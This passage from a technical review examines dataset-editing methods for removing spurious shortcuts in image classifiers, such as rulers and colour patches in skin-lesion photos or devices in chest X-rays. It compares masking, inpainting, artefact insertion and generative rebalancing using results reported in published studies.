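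The runway task was also easier to repair in some ways. It had only one shortcut, every image had an edited copy, and runways differ from streets in many ways besides aeroplanes, so the classifier had other evidence to use. The COCO figure is an average over 29 shortcuts, including eight whose balanced scores didn't improve. Because the tasks differ in all these ways at once, the experiments can't show which difference mattered most. The 1-point gain is probably the better guide for a dataset with many overlapping object shortcuts.

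### Correlations that don't become shortcuts

Plumb and colleagues also built controlled training sets of 2,000 COCO images for 13 pairs of objects and varied *p* from 0.025 to 0.975. For five of the pairs, balanced accuracy barely fell even as *p* approached 1, so the classifier made little or no use of an almost perfect shortcut.

They compared methods on the other eight pairs. SPIRE gave the highest balanced accuracy when *p* was at most 0.2 or at least 0.8, while no method made much difference at 0.4 or 0.6. To test whether the choice of images mattered, they also ran a version of QCEC with the same grey boxes as SPIRE. SPIRE still had higher balanced accuracy and a smaller recall gap, though QCEC shrank the hallucination gap somewhat more.

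*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the five pairs. In its simplified model, a network learns the spurious feature faster than the relevant one when *βs*(2*α* − 1) > *βc*, where *βs* and *βc* are the strengths of the spurious and relevant features and *α* is the fraction of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. When *α* = 0.95, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the relevant one. If an object is easy to recognise by itself, the spurious feature may never be that strong.

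Shortcuts can also appear without a correlation. People are in 54% of COCO's toothbrush images and 54% of all its images, but the toothbrush-person pair was still among the 29 that SPIRE flagged. Because the two objects are already almost independent, SPIRE's formula yields hardly any edits, and balancing can do little here.

A correlation therefore isn't enough reason to edit a dataset unless a removal test confirms the shortcut.

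### Aiming for rare combinations

The same kind of shortcut persists in newer models. *Stranger Things* (Gairola, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared models' scores on COCO images that show objects in typical and unusual combinations. The models tested, including some pretrained on billions of images, scored 5 to 11 points lower on the unusual combinations.

Their remedy pastes extra objects into training images, favouring objects that rarely appear with the largest object already in the image. An object that never appears with that one in COCO is almost six times as likely to be chosen as an object that appears with it about as often as expected by chance. Unlike SPIRE, this rule doesn't calculate how many added images would balance the data.

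For one classifier, this reduced the gap on real images from 5.5 points to 3.9. Pasting objects without the rule reduced it to 4.1, so most of the improvement came from pasting alone. The full method also adds some generated scenes and averages two sets of network weights, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate.

Targeting made more difference in *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026), which generated whole images. The paper compared two ways of doubling each dataset. One added generic images of each class from the image generator Stable Diffusion, and the other grouped the training images by appearance and generated more of the rarer kinds. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.5% with the generic images and rose to 77.5% with the targeted ones. CelebA is a collection of celebrity faces where the task is to recognise blond hair and few of the blond people are men.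 There, worst-group accuracy fell from 44.6% to 44.1% with generic images and rose to 49.8% with targeted ones. Each figure comes from a single random seed, but targeted images also did better on a third dataset.

### When more images stop helping

Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025), in *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, varied the number of edited face images they added to CelebA. With 2,000 edited images of non-blond women, worst-group accuracy was 87.1% after adding 2,000 edited images of blond men and 86.7% after adding 4,000. The extra images brought no visible benefit, though the difference is too small to show that they did harm.

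Editing more images can also mean editing the wrong ones. Yazdan Parast and colleagues replace the relevant feature, for example by turning a landbird on land into a waterbird. They select the images that are easiest for the original classifier, assuming that these follow the shortcut. Of the 1,300 landbirds they selected from the Waterbirds dataset, only eight were on water. But to get enough waterbirds, they had to take all 1,113, including the 56 on land. Turning those 56 into landbirds produces more landbirds on land, which strengthens the correlation.

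In another experiment, adding more images kept helping, but with diminishing returns. In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) generated images of 20 kinds of COCO object without their usual companions, such as skis without a person. The first 18,000 generated images raised mean average precision on real images of objects without their usual companions from 24.1 to 27.2, and another 78,000 raised it to 29.5.

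Filtering the generated images mattered about as much as adding more. When Liang and colleagues used 18,000 images without first discarding those that still showed the object that usually appears with the target, the score was 25.7 instead of 27.2. The generated images also introduced new correlations, such as wine glasses with dining tables, so an editor should recount how often objects appear together after adding the images.

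Balancing group sizes doesn't guarantee an improvement either. On NICO, a dataset of objects in different contexts, Liang and colleagues added 229,000 images to make every group the same size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 35.0% to 49.2% with their generator, which they had tuned to each training image, but fell to 33.5% with the same number of images from an untuned generator.

The number of real examples also limits how much generated images can add. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) points out that images generated from the same few originals don't provide independent information about the wider population. A generator trained on only 56 images of waterbirds on land can produce thousands more, but it may repeat the same few birds and forests. Putting land backgrounds behind waterbirds photographed on water avoids part of this problem, though the variety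 of the new images still depends on how many different backgrounds the editor can supply.

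## Covering the shortcut with noise or plain colour

The simplest edit paints over the spurious feature. It needs a mask and something to put inside it, but no generative model:

1. Take a training image and the mask that marks the spurious feature.
2. Choose a fill, such as grey, random noise or pixels from elsewhere in the image.
3. Replace the pixels inside the mask with the fill and leave the others unchanged.
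4. Add the result to the training set with its original label, and repeat with other random fills to make more copies.

If the original images stay in the training set alongside copies with the feature covered, the feature's presence still predicts the label. Suppose 95 of 100 malignant lesions have a ruler beside them, and 5 of 100 benign ones do too. Adding a covered copy of each of the 100 images with rulers gives 100 malignant and 100 benign images without a ruler, so the absence of a ruler no longer predicts the label. But 95 of the 100 images that still show a ruler are malignant. To fix that, an editor has to drop those originals or add rulers to benign images.

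This arithmetic holds only if the covered patch looks like ordinary skin. A visible grey patch would itself predict the label, like the grey boxes in the racket example, because 95 of the 100 patches would be on malignant images.

When the spurious feature is just a colour or shade, a random fill can remove the shade that usually appears with the image's class and sometimes replace it with one that usually appears with another class.

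### Turning corrected explanations into training images

*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) introduced CAIPI, a method that lets a person correct a classifier's explanations and turns the corrections into training examples. CAIPI selects an informative example, predicts its label and highlights the parts that contributed most to the prediction. It finds these parts with LIME, which removes different combinations of parts from the example and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses.

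If the prediction is wrong, the person supplies the right label. If the prediction is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks the irrelevant parts. For each marked part, CAIPI adds *c* copies of the example with that part changed and the label kept. The classifier then trains on the enlarged dataset, and the cycle repeats.

CAIPI can change a marked part by giving it random values, switching it to an alternative value or copying the same part from another example of the same class. Copying can leave a shortcut in place. If nearly every malignant image has a ruler, a part copied from another malignant image will usually contain a ruler too.

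Teso and Kersting explain why the copies should work for a linear classifier with two features, only the first of which is relevant. Its score is *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + *b*, where *φ*₁ and *φ*₂ are the features and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their weights. Max-margin training keeps every example on the correct side of the boundary and at least a fixed distance from it, and only the examples at exactly that distance determine the weights.

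Suppose two copies of an image lie at that distance and differ only in the irrelevant feature, which is 0.2 in one and 0.9 in the other. Their scores are equal, so 0.2*w*₂ = 0.9*w*₂, and *w*₂ must be zero. With more features, the weight vector must be orthogonal (at right angles) to the difference between the copies, so whatever the editor randomised has no effect on the score.

This is only a tendency, because the two copies don't both have to lie at the margin. If *w*₂ is not zero, one copy scores worse than the other, and training has to accommodate the worse one. A large weight on the irrelevant feature therefore makes a wide margin harder to achieve.

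The effect also depended on the classifier. Teso and Kersting made small coloured images whose labels fitted two rules equally well, one about the corner pixels and one about the top row. They then added copies that supported only one of the rules. The copies had little effect on a standard max-margin classifier, which could use both rules at once, but clearly steered a version that favours using few features towards the supported rule.

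### The decoy test

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 small grey images of clothing in ten classes. They added a 4 × 4 patch, or decoy, to a randomly chosen corner of each image. The patch's shade depended on the label in the training images but was random in the test images.

They compared the copies with a gradient penalty, which changes the training objective to discourage the network from responding to small changes in the marked pixels. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, give the full results:

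| Correction | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 48% |
| 1 copy per image | 93% | 82% |
| 3 copies per image | 92% | 85% |
| 5 copies per image | 92% | 85% |
| Gradient penalty | 89% | 85% |

One copy per image brought most of the improvement. Teso and Kersting write that with additional copies the method scored higher than the gradient penalty, but both scores round to 85%, and Schramowski and colleagues call them similar. The copies work with any classifier, whereas the penalty needs one with gradients. However, five copies per image make the training set six times as large.

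The test was easy because the corrections were simulated and perfect. Every copy had exactly the right pixels randomised, and nobody had to spot the decoy in an explanation. The decoy also covered only 16 of the 784 pixels and sat in a corner, so randomising it did little damage to the clothing. The result shows that the copies work when the mask is right, but not that people can supply such masks.

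A variant in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) edits a much larger area. It keeps the person in each photograph unchanged and alters everything else, for example by inverting the colours or reducing the number of shades. The paper also proposes training on these edited copies with the gradient penalty, since the two methods act on different parts of training.

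### Which fill works best

No fill is neutral. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which covers parts of images to explain classifiers, points out that blurring a region removes detail but keeps its average colour. A flat colour removes more, but looks unlike any real surface because photographs always contain some noise. As a compromise, the paper fills the region with noise and then blurs it.

*Towards Robust Classification Model by Counterfactual and Invariant Data Generation* (Chang, Adam and Goldenberg, 2021) compares ways to fill the edited region in two kinds of edit. One alters the background and keeps the label. The other covers the relevant object and changes the label to "not" the original class, so training penalises the classifier for still predicting that class.

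Waterbirds has only two classes, so an image without a waterbird is labelled "landbird". Covering the gull in a photo of a lake therefore produces an empty lake labelled "landbird", and the same lake now appears once with each label. To classify both images correctly, the classifier has to detect whether the gull is there.

The table shows the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over three training runs, measured on test images with mismatched birds and backgrounds. Ordinary training gave a mean accuracy of 76.1%. These figures combine both mismatched groups, so they are not worst-group accuracies.

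| Fill | Bird covered, label changed | Background disturbed, label kept |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 81.9% ± 4.9 | Not tested |
| Noise | 73.2% ± 1.2 | 80.7% ± 0.2 |
| Shuffled pixels from the same region | 71.7% ± 0.6 | 79.6% ± 0.5 |
| Tiles copied from the background | 81.6% ± 3.6 | Not tested |
| GAN inpainting | 85.6% ± 0.3 | Not tested |

Noise and shuffled pixels helped when they covered the background but did harm when they covered the bird. This is probably because a patch of noise is easier to detect than a missing bird, so the network can treat edited images separately and keep its shortcut, as in the 1,000-image example. Grey patches should have the same weakness, yet they did better on average, though their results varied so much between runs that their rank is uncertain.

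Combining GAN inpainting of the bird with noise in the background raised accuracy on images with mismatched backgrounds to 89.6%, and adding a gradient penalty raised it to 90.6%, but accuracy on images with matching backgrounds fell from 98.4% to 94.8%. The penalty alone gave only 77.6% on mismatched images. When Chang and colleagues made it much stronger, attribution maps focused more on the bird but accuracy on mismatched images fell to 72.4%, so a map that highlights the right region is weak evidence that the model has stopped using the shortcut.

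The best edit differed between datasets. Chang and colleagues tested models on ImageNet-9, which groups ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, using images that placed objects on backgrounds from another class. Shuffling the background pixels of the training images raised accuracy from 47.5% to 53.3%, while replacing the object using GAN inpainting raised it to 50.0%. Shuffling also raised accuracy on ordinary images from 82.0% to 83.5%, so part of its benefit probably came from more examples of each object.

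The gains nearly vanished on wildlife camera photographs, where the test images came from new locations. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.702, while grey, noise, shuffling, tiles and GAN inpainting gave between 0.689 and 0.709, well within the variation between runs. These backgrounds differ in lighting and obstructions as well as scenery, and the GAN had not been trained on such images.

A newer comparison, *Semantic Flip* (2026), also ranks inpainting first and noise last. It removes objects from images to teach a question-answering system to decline questions about things that aren't visible. With the same masks, filling with the image's average colour scored about 2.5 points below inpainting, grey about 4.5 below and noise about 6.5 below. These edits remove the relevant object, as Chang and colleagues did when they covered birds, so they don't show which fill is best for covering a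 shortcut such as a ruler.

The choice of fill also matters in testing. Schramowski and colleagues trained a network to distinguish diseased from healthy sugar beet leaves, and it reached 99% accuracy partly by using the gel under the leaves. Accuracy fell to 81% when they filled the background with its own average colour, and to 50%, no better than guessing, when they used the average colour of the whole image. Testing with only the first fill would have made the network's reliance on the gel look much smaller.

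Noise can be a better fill than a plain colour when the model being trained is a generator. *PCaPaint* (2026) examines diffusion models that draw tumours into medical scans. An earlier model, trained with a constant fill in the region to be redrawn, learned to restore the healthy tissue instead of drawing a tumour. The paper proves that, under simplifying assumptions, training penalises this shortcut more when the fill is noise.

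### Disturbing a feature without removing it

An edit can help even if the spurious feature remains visible and still predicts the label. In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) argue that disturbing a spurious feature makes a network learn it more slowly, which leaves time to learn the relevant features before the network fits every training image and has little left to learn.

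In their simplified model, the time a network needs to learn a spurious feature is inversely proportional to the difference between the feature's frequencies in the two classes. If a mark appears in 50% of cat images and 10% of dog images, the difference is 40 percentage points. If an edit left only one mark in five recognisable, the difference would fall to 8 points and learning the mark would take about five times as long.

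Shen and colleagues tested the idea on cat and dog photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images. They added a row of random pixel values to some of the images, in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. In one version of the training set, the row stayed in a fixed position, such as row 9 for cats and row 22 for dogs. In another, they moved it up or down by at most two pixels in each pass through the data and changed nothing else.

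When the two classes' rows started next to each other, at 15 and 16, shifting them made their positions overlap. When they started at 9 and 22, each row stayed in its own half of the image, so its position still identified the class. Even then, shifting the rows could improve accuracy on test images without them. Randomly cropping the whole image sometimes helped more, probably because it also shifted the relevant features.

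This suggests that a mask with a few missed pixels can still be useful. But Shen and colleagues only sketch the argument for spurious features. Their full proofs concern random noise and rare relevant features, and describe the network when it first fits the training data. With longer training, the network might still learn a feature that is harder to learn.

The cat-and-dog experiment drew new shifts throughout training, so it was not static editing. In a separate experiment on all of CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues made the altered copies once and kept them fixed. Training on 25,000 original images and one altered copy of each worked almost as well as training on 50,000 different images. Fixed copies can therefore help, though this experiment had no planted shortcut.

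### Masking frequencies instead of pixels

Some shortcuts are spread across the whole image, so there is no single region to cover. Any image is a sum of waves of different frequencies, with low frequencies carrying broad shapes and high ones fine detail. A classifier may recognise a class from a few of these frequencies.

In *DFM-X*, Wang, Brune and colleagues (2023) mask image frequencies. They first train a classifier, then remove one frequency at a time from the images of each class. If accuracy drops by more than a set amount, they put the frequency back and add it to a map of those the classifier depends on for that class. They then filter a truck image, for example, to keep only the frequencies important for another class, and leave the label as "truck". A new network trained on these images has to recognise trucks from frequencies that the first one used for the other class.

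On CIFAR-10, filtering half of the training images barely changed accuracy on clean test images, which was 92.10% with filtering and 92.15% without. Accuracy on images damaged by noise, blur, fog and other corruptions rose from 77.49% to 81.4%. AugMix, a general augmentation method that does not target shortcuts, reached 83.47% on the damaged images, and combining it with filtering gave 84.56%.

These results show greater robustness to damaged images, but Wang and colleagues did not test their method on a known spurious feature. They also compute the frequency maps from test images, so training uses some information about the test set. Like Shen and colleagues' moving rows, the filtered images change throughout training, although an editor could save a fixed set.

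### How masking fails

Covered images can be so unnatural that a network responds to the cover itself. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes an example in which convolutional networks misclassified an image no matter which small part of it was removed. They seemed to rely on the pattern of the mask instead of the visible pixels. Training on masked copies gets a network used to such images, but what it learns from them may not carry over to normal images, as the grey-background version of Waterbirds showed.

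Covering a large area can also remove useful context. Sourget and colleagues tested their chest X-ray classifiers on complete images from another collection. For effusion, the classifier trained on full images had an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for one trained on a rectangle around the lungs. The classifier trained only on the outlined lungs scored 0.53, which was worse than the 0.63 for one trained with the lungs removed. Part of the loss may come from training on masked images and testing on complete ones. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the classifier trained only on the lungs did best, with 0.60 against 0.56 for full images.

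A third problem is that the outline of a mask can reveal what it covers. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) gives the example of an obelisk, whose colour is close to the grey of a typical mask, so a grey patch in the same shape still looks much like an obelisk.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much masks alone can reveal about an image's class. They used attribution maps to mark the most important pixels in CIFAR-10 images, then trained a classifier on only the masks. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier trained on full images. A mask around a ruler should reveal less about the lesion, since it doesn't follow the lesion's shape.

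Rong and colleagues express the problem as an equation, where *C* is the class, *M* the mask, *x*′ the filled image and *I* the amount of information that two things share:

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

The left side is all the information the filled image contains about the class. The first term on the right is the information the pixels provide when the mask is already known, and the second is the information in the mask alone. The last term is the information the mask would still add once the filled image is known. If the fill is a colour that appears nowhere else, the mask can be recovered from the image, so the last term is zero and all the mask's information about the class leaks into the image.

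One remedy is to cover the object with a rectangle, which hides its shape. Chang and colleagues did this on ImageNet-9, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) does it for the same reason. However, a rectangle covers more of the object's surroundings, and the rectangle's size and position can still be informative.

The other remedy is to use a fill that makes the mask harder to detect. Rong and colleagues set each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with the four direct neighbours weighted twice as much as the diagonal ones, and add a little noise. A network trained to find the filled pixels made almost no mistakes when the fill was a constant colour, but many more with this blend. An average of neighbours can't recreate skin texture or hair across a large hole, which is the usual reason for using a generative model instead. On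 skin lesions, however, a plainly masked baseline did better than diffusion.

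## Inpainting artefacts out of medical images

Inpainting can remove a ruler from a skin photograph without leaving an obvious patch of grey or noise. But the software has to generate whatever the ruler covered, and there is usually no photograph of the same skin without the ruler to check the result against.

### Removing coloured patches from skin photographs

*Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) provides the fullest worked example. It uses 21,804 photographs from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public collection of skin lesion images. Coloured patches, elliptical charts for calibrating colour, appear in 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones, so a patch always indicates a benign lesion in these images.

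Nauta and colleagues first trained a standard image network, VGG16, on 80% of the photographs, adjusting only its final layers. They then edited the training images and trained a second classifier of the same design:

1. Mark the patches by dividing each image into superpixels and comparing their colours with an average skin tone. Nauta and colleagues reused masks that another team had made this way.
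2. Widen each mask using a 9 × 9-pixel ellipse, because some masks missed the rim of a patch.
3. Train the inpainting network on skin without patches. The network, GMCNN, had already learned to fill holes in celebrity portraits. Nauta and colleagues trained it further on patch-free images with random ellipses cut out near the edges.
4. Fill every marked patch in the training set and keep the label "benign".
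5. Train the new classifier on the edited set.

GMCNN is trained as a GAN. Its generator takes an image with a hole and predicts the missing pixels. One part of the training objective measures how far the predicted pixels are from the real ones. By itself, this would favour a blurry average of all the plausible fills. The discriminator counteracts this because blurry fills are easy to tell from real skin.

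### Removal worked better than insertion

Nauta and colleagues tested both classifiers by removing patches from benign test images and inserting patches into malignant ones. Specificity is the share of benign lesions classified correctly, and sensitivity is the share of malignant lesions classified correctly.

| Test images | Measure | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
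| Benign, with a patch | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| The same images, patch removed | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, no patch | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| The same images, patch inserted | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

Removing the patch changed the original classifier's answer on 21.1% of the benign images, but changed the retrained classifier's answer on only 0.6%. With the patches removed, the original classifier still had a specificity of 0.788, so it didn't need them to recognise many of these lesions as benign. These lesions may be easier cases, because its specificity was only 0.537 on benign images that never had a patch, a difference not visible in its overall specificity of 0.750.

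Inserting a patch is the more dangerous case, because a clinic might photograph a cancer with a calibration chart beside it. Nauta and colleagues cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant ones, excluding images where the patch covered part of the lesion. The original classifier then missed 81% of the cancers. The retrained classifier still missed 49%, although no image in its training set was supposed to contain a patch.

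Nauta and colleagues checked whether the patches had changed the predictions by hiding something useful in the surrounding skin. When they inpainted the same areas instead, the predictions changed much less, so the patches themselves were responsible.

They hypothesise that patches had become unfamiliar to the retrained classifier, which made its predictions unreliable. In a linear model, for example, training changes the weight on a feature in proportion to the feature's value in the training images. If no training image has a patch, the patch feature is always zero, so its weight stays where it started unless a separate penalty shrinks it. A patch that appears later can then affect the score, because the model was never trained to ignore it.

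Unfamiliarity may not fully explain the effect. Inserting a patch lowered the retrained classifier's estimate of malignancy in 93.4% of the images, but a merely confusing object might have raised it more often. Some coloured rims may have survived the editing, or the colours may resemble features the network associates with benign skin. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

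Retraining also made the classifier slightly less sensitive to cancer on ordinary images. Across the whole test set, sensitivity fell from 0.902 to 0.868, or about 17 more missed cancers out of 492, while specificity rose from 0.750 to 0.775. Both classifiers used the same threshold, so a slightly lower threshold for the retrained one might catch some of the missed cancers but produce more false alarms.

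Every inpainted region in the new training set was in a benign image, so the inpainting itself could have become a new shortcut. Nauta and colleagues suggest inpainting random regions if that happens.

### Inserting artefacts into every class

The opposite strategy is to add artefacts until they no longer help a model predict the label. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2025), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness*, inserted artefacts into training images at random, regardless of the label. They did this during training, but an editor could instead make a fixed set of altered copies beforehand.

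The study covered rulers and the black frames that some skin-imaging devices leave around a picture. In a sample of about 4,000 labelled images, frames appeared in 26% of malignant cases and 5% of benign ones, and rulers in 29% and 21%. Training used six frame images and 411 ruler cut-outs, scaled and rotated at random. Testing used separate artefacts.

To test a classifier, they inserted an artefact into every test image and counted how many predictions changed. They also measured F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. The table compares ordinary training with training in which each image had a 50% chance of receiving the artefact, the rate they generally recommend.

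| Network and artefact | Predictions changed by the artefact | F1 on original images | F1 with the artefact inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, frame | 25.6% → 0.7% | 88.2 → 88.2 | 51.9 → 87.1 |
| DenseNet, ruler | 1.9% → 1.2% | 89.6 → 88.9 | 84.8 → 88.6 |
| EfficientNet, frame | 6.7% → 4.1% | 86.6 → 79.1 | 73.8 → 73.2 |
| EfficientNet, ruler | 2.3% → 2.1% | 87.9 → 89.0 | 76.7 → 81.6 |
| Vision Transformer, frame | 66.6% → 2.1% | 88.9 → 90.2 | 32.2 → 86.9 |
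| Vision Transformer, ruler | 2.5% → 0.5% | 88.9 → 80.3 | 87.5 → 80.2 |

Training with inserted frames almost eliminated their effect on DenseNet and the Vision Transformer, without reducing performance on original images. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe the overall increase in errors as negligible, but performance fell substantially in two cases. EfficientNet trained with frames lost 7.5 points on original images and gained nothing on framed ones. The Vision Transformer trained with rulers became more consistent between images with and without rulers, but lost more than 7 points on both.

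The results also vary erratically with the insertion rate. At a rate of 75%, inserting a ruler changed 3.9% of the Vision Transformer's predictions, compared with 2.5% after ordinary training. Variation between training runs may explain some of this.

Random insertion weakens the correlation but doesn't remove it, because the original artefacts stay in the images. If 26% of malignant and 5% of benign images already have a frame, adding one to a random half of all images raises these shares to about 63% and 53%. Frames are then 1.2 times as common in malignant images as in benign ones, down from five times. Inserting a frame into every image would make the shares equal, but then no training image would be without one. EfficientNet's F1 on original images fell to 73.0 when it was trained this way.

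### Choosing between removal and insertion

No direct comparison shows which strategy is better. Inserting a patch changed the prediction to benign for 69.5% of malignant lesions before the network was retrained without patches, and for 33.5% afterwards. Random insertion during training led to a 39-fold reduction in how often adding a frame changed DenseNet's prediction. These results are not directly comparable because the experiments used different artefacts, networks and test images. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues also tested their classifiers with the pasting technique they had used in training, which probably favours insertion.

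Removing artefacts requires an accurate mask for each one in the training set and a convincing reconstruction of the skin behind it. Inserting them requires only a small library of cut-outs, but the library must be varied enough, since a clinic may use a ruler unlike any in it. The inserted cut-outs can also cover the lesion.

If the classifier might be used on images that show a cancer beside the artefact, and nobody will edit those images first, it needs training examples of that combination. An editor could inpaint all the patches and then paste patches into a random half of each class, which would break the original correlation and teach the classifier to ignore patches. Neither study tested this, though SPIRE's gain on lesions with stickers is encouraging evidence for rebalancing both classes.

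### Several weak artefacts at once

Removing one artefact can leave others for the classifier to use. For example, when Nauta and colleagues inpainted random parts of their test images, a few predictions of malignancy dropped sharply because the inpainting had erased ruler marks.

For *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila labelled seven types of artefact by hand in 2,594 ISIC images and 872 images from a teaching atlas: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. Each artefact was only modestly correlated with malignancy. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that a network may combine several weak clues or, more likely, use differences in equipment that people can't see.

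They replaced everything outside the lesion with the corresponding pixels of the average training image instead of inpainting it, so every image had the same background in training and testing. AUC on ISIC fell from 0.863 to 0.815. With the lesion hidden behind a black box covering at least 70% of the image, AUC was 0.711 with the original background and 0.598 with the average one. The background therefore accounted for about half of the above-chance performance in that test. The size and position of the box probably accounted for some of the rest.

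They then built "trap sets", in which the artefacts correlate strongly with malignancy in training and the correlation is reversed in testing. They compared background replacement with a method that trains extra classifiers to detect the artefacts. This method reverses the classifiers' training signal so that the main network learns features from which artefacts are hard to detect. The table gives AUC for ResNet-18, a small standard network.

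| Training method | Trap test | Skin images from the atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.447 | 0.722 |
| Background replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 |
| Artefact detection reversed | 0.514 | 0.760 |

Replacing the background helped most on the trap test but slightly hurt performance on the independent atlas. With a larger network, it raised the trap score only from 0.526 to 0.558 and lowered the atlas score from 0.785 to 0.724. The skin around a lesion may contain useful information, which the replacement erases along with the artefacts.

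Bissoto and colleagues also point out that hair, gel bubbles and rulers often lie on top of the lesion, where changing the background can't remove them. They conclude that methods should separate artefacts from the diagnosis inside the network instead of in the pixels. Their results are good evidence against relying on background replacement alone, but weaker evidence against inpainting, which the study did not test. Inpainting could remove a hair from a lesion, but it would have to invent the part of the lesion underneath.

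### Repainting everything except the lesion

Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *MaskMedPaint*, protect the relevant feature instead of marking the spurious one. This is useful when nobody can draw a mask around the shortcut, as when two hospitals' images differ in contrast and labelling. The method assumes a large labelled dataset from one source and about 100 unlabelled images from the place where the classifier will work, which they call the target:

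1. Train Stable Diffusion further on the labelled images, with the class name in each text prompt.
2. Remove the relevant feature from each target image by inpainting, then train the generator to associate the remaining backgrounds with a made-up phrase.
3. Mask the lesion in each labelled image so that it can't change, and have the generator repaint everything else in the target's style.
4. Train the classifier on the original and repainted images together.

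For their skin experiment, Jin and colleagues built a dataset in which all 228 malignant training images had a ruler and none of the 811 benign ones did. The target data had the reverse pattern. The table shows accuracy on test images that follow each pattern, with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions. The last column is the average of the other two. The "oracle" is a classifier trained on a larger dataset that included real examples of both patterns.

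| Training images | Ruler pattern as in training | Ruler pattern reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.930 | 0.146 | 0.538 |
| Everything except the lesion masked | 0.671 | 0.385 | 0.528 |
| MaskMedPaint | 0.746 | 0.344 | 0.545 |
| Oracle | 0.628 | 0.742 | 0.685 |

MaskMedPaint more than doubled accuracy on images with the reversed pattern, but plain masking did slightly better, within the margin of error. Both still scored below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the classifiers probably still relied on something that matched the old pattern. Most of the improvement on reversed images was offset by lower accuracy on the others, so the averages barely changed, and there was little sign that the classifiers had become better at recognising cancer.

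The original images may be part of the problem. According to a separate ruler detector, repainting removed the ruler from 46.9% of malignant images and added one to 39.3% of benign images. So 53% of the repainted malignant images and 39% of the repainted benign ones had a ruler, which is fairly close to random. But if the training set contains one repainted copy of each original, the overall shares are 77% and 20%, and a ruler still strongly predicts malignancy.

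The text prompts may explain why the repainted images weren't fully balanced. They included the word "malignant", which the generator had learned only from images with rulers.

Jin and colleagues trained a classifier on only 1,408 chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested it on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). AUC on the NIH images, averaged over four conditions and a "no finding" label, rose from 0.490 to 0.546. The gain was larger than the margin of error, but 0.546 is barely above chance and far too low for diagnosis. The classifier scored about 0.71 on images from the Boston hospital.

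Protecting the lesion mattered, because the classifiers kept following the ruler when the generator edited whole skin images or created new ones from text alone. The method still depends on real images, and with only 10 to 20 target images, the generator tended to memorise them. On Waterbirds, adding 2,500 generated images helped about as much as adding 100 real ones from the target. A hospital that can obtain and label 100 real images may find that easier than training a generator. Jin and colleagues recommend using real images whenever possible.

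### Tubes and pacemakers in chest X-rays

Classifiers can easily use medical devices as shortcuts because the devices often indicate treatment. For example, doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a classifier can identify the collapse from the drain. This is of little use for patients who have not yet been treated. Devices are also harder to remove from an image than a patch of colour on skin, because they can cross the ribs, heart and lungs.

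Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, remove devices without a hand-drawn mask. Their method, FastDiME, adds noise to an X-ray and then removes it in steps with a diffusion model. At each step, a classifier that detects pacemakers guides the image towards "no pacemaker", while a penalty keeps it close to the original. For the second half of the process, the software marks the pixels that have changed most and restores the rest:

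edited image = *M* × new image + (1 − *M*) × original image

*M* is 1 inside the automatically chosen mask and 0 outside it. The software adds a matching amount of noise to the original before combining the two. FastDiME also estimates the finished image in one calculation at each step, whereas an earlier method ran the full denoising process each time. This cut the time for editing 1,000 photographs of faces from about 12 hours to 46 minutes.

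On average, the edits shifted the artefact detector's confidence by 0.76 for pacemakers, but only 0.37 for rulers and 0.22 for chest drains, where 1 would be a complete reversal. Drains may be harder to edit because they are long and thin and can resemble other lines in an X-ray. *MedDiME* (2026) uses a faster type of diffusion method that works on compressed images, but its evaluation on the same X-ray collection covers only pacemakers.

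Weng and colleagues used the edits to test classifiers, not to retrain them. They trained three classifiers to detect an enlarged heart, with pacemakers in 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased training images. Adding or removing a pacemaker changed their predictions by an average of 0.36, 0.15 and 0.12, respectively. As expected, the effect was larger when more of the diseased images had pacemakers, but it persisted in the classifier trained on balanced data (50%), so some of it may come from other changes that the editing made to the X-rays.

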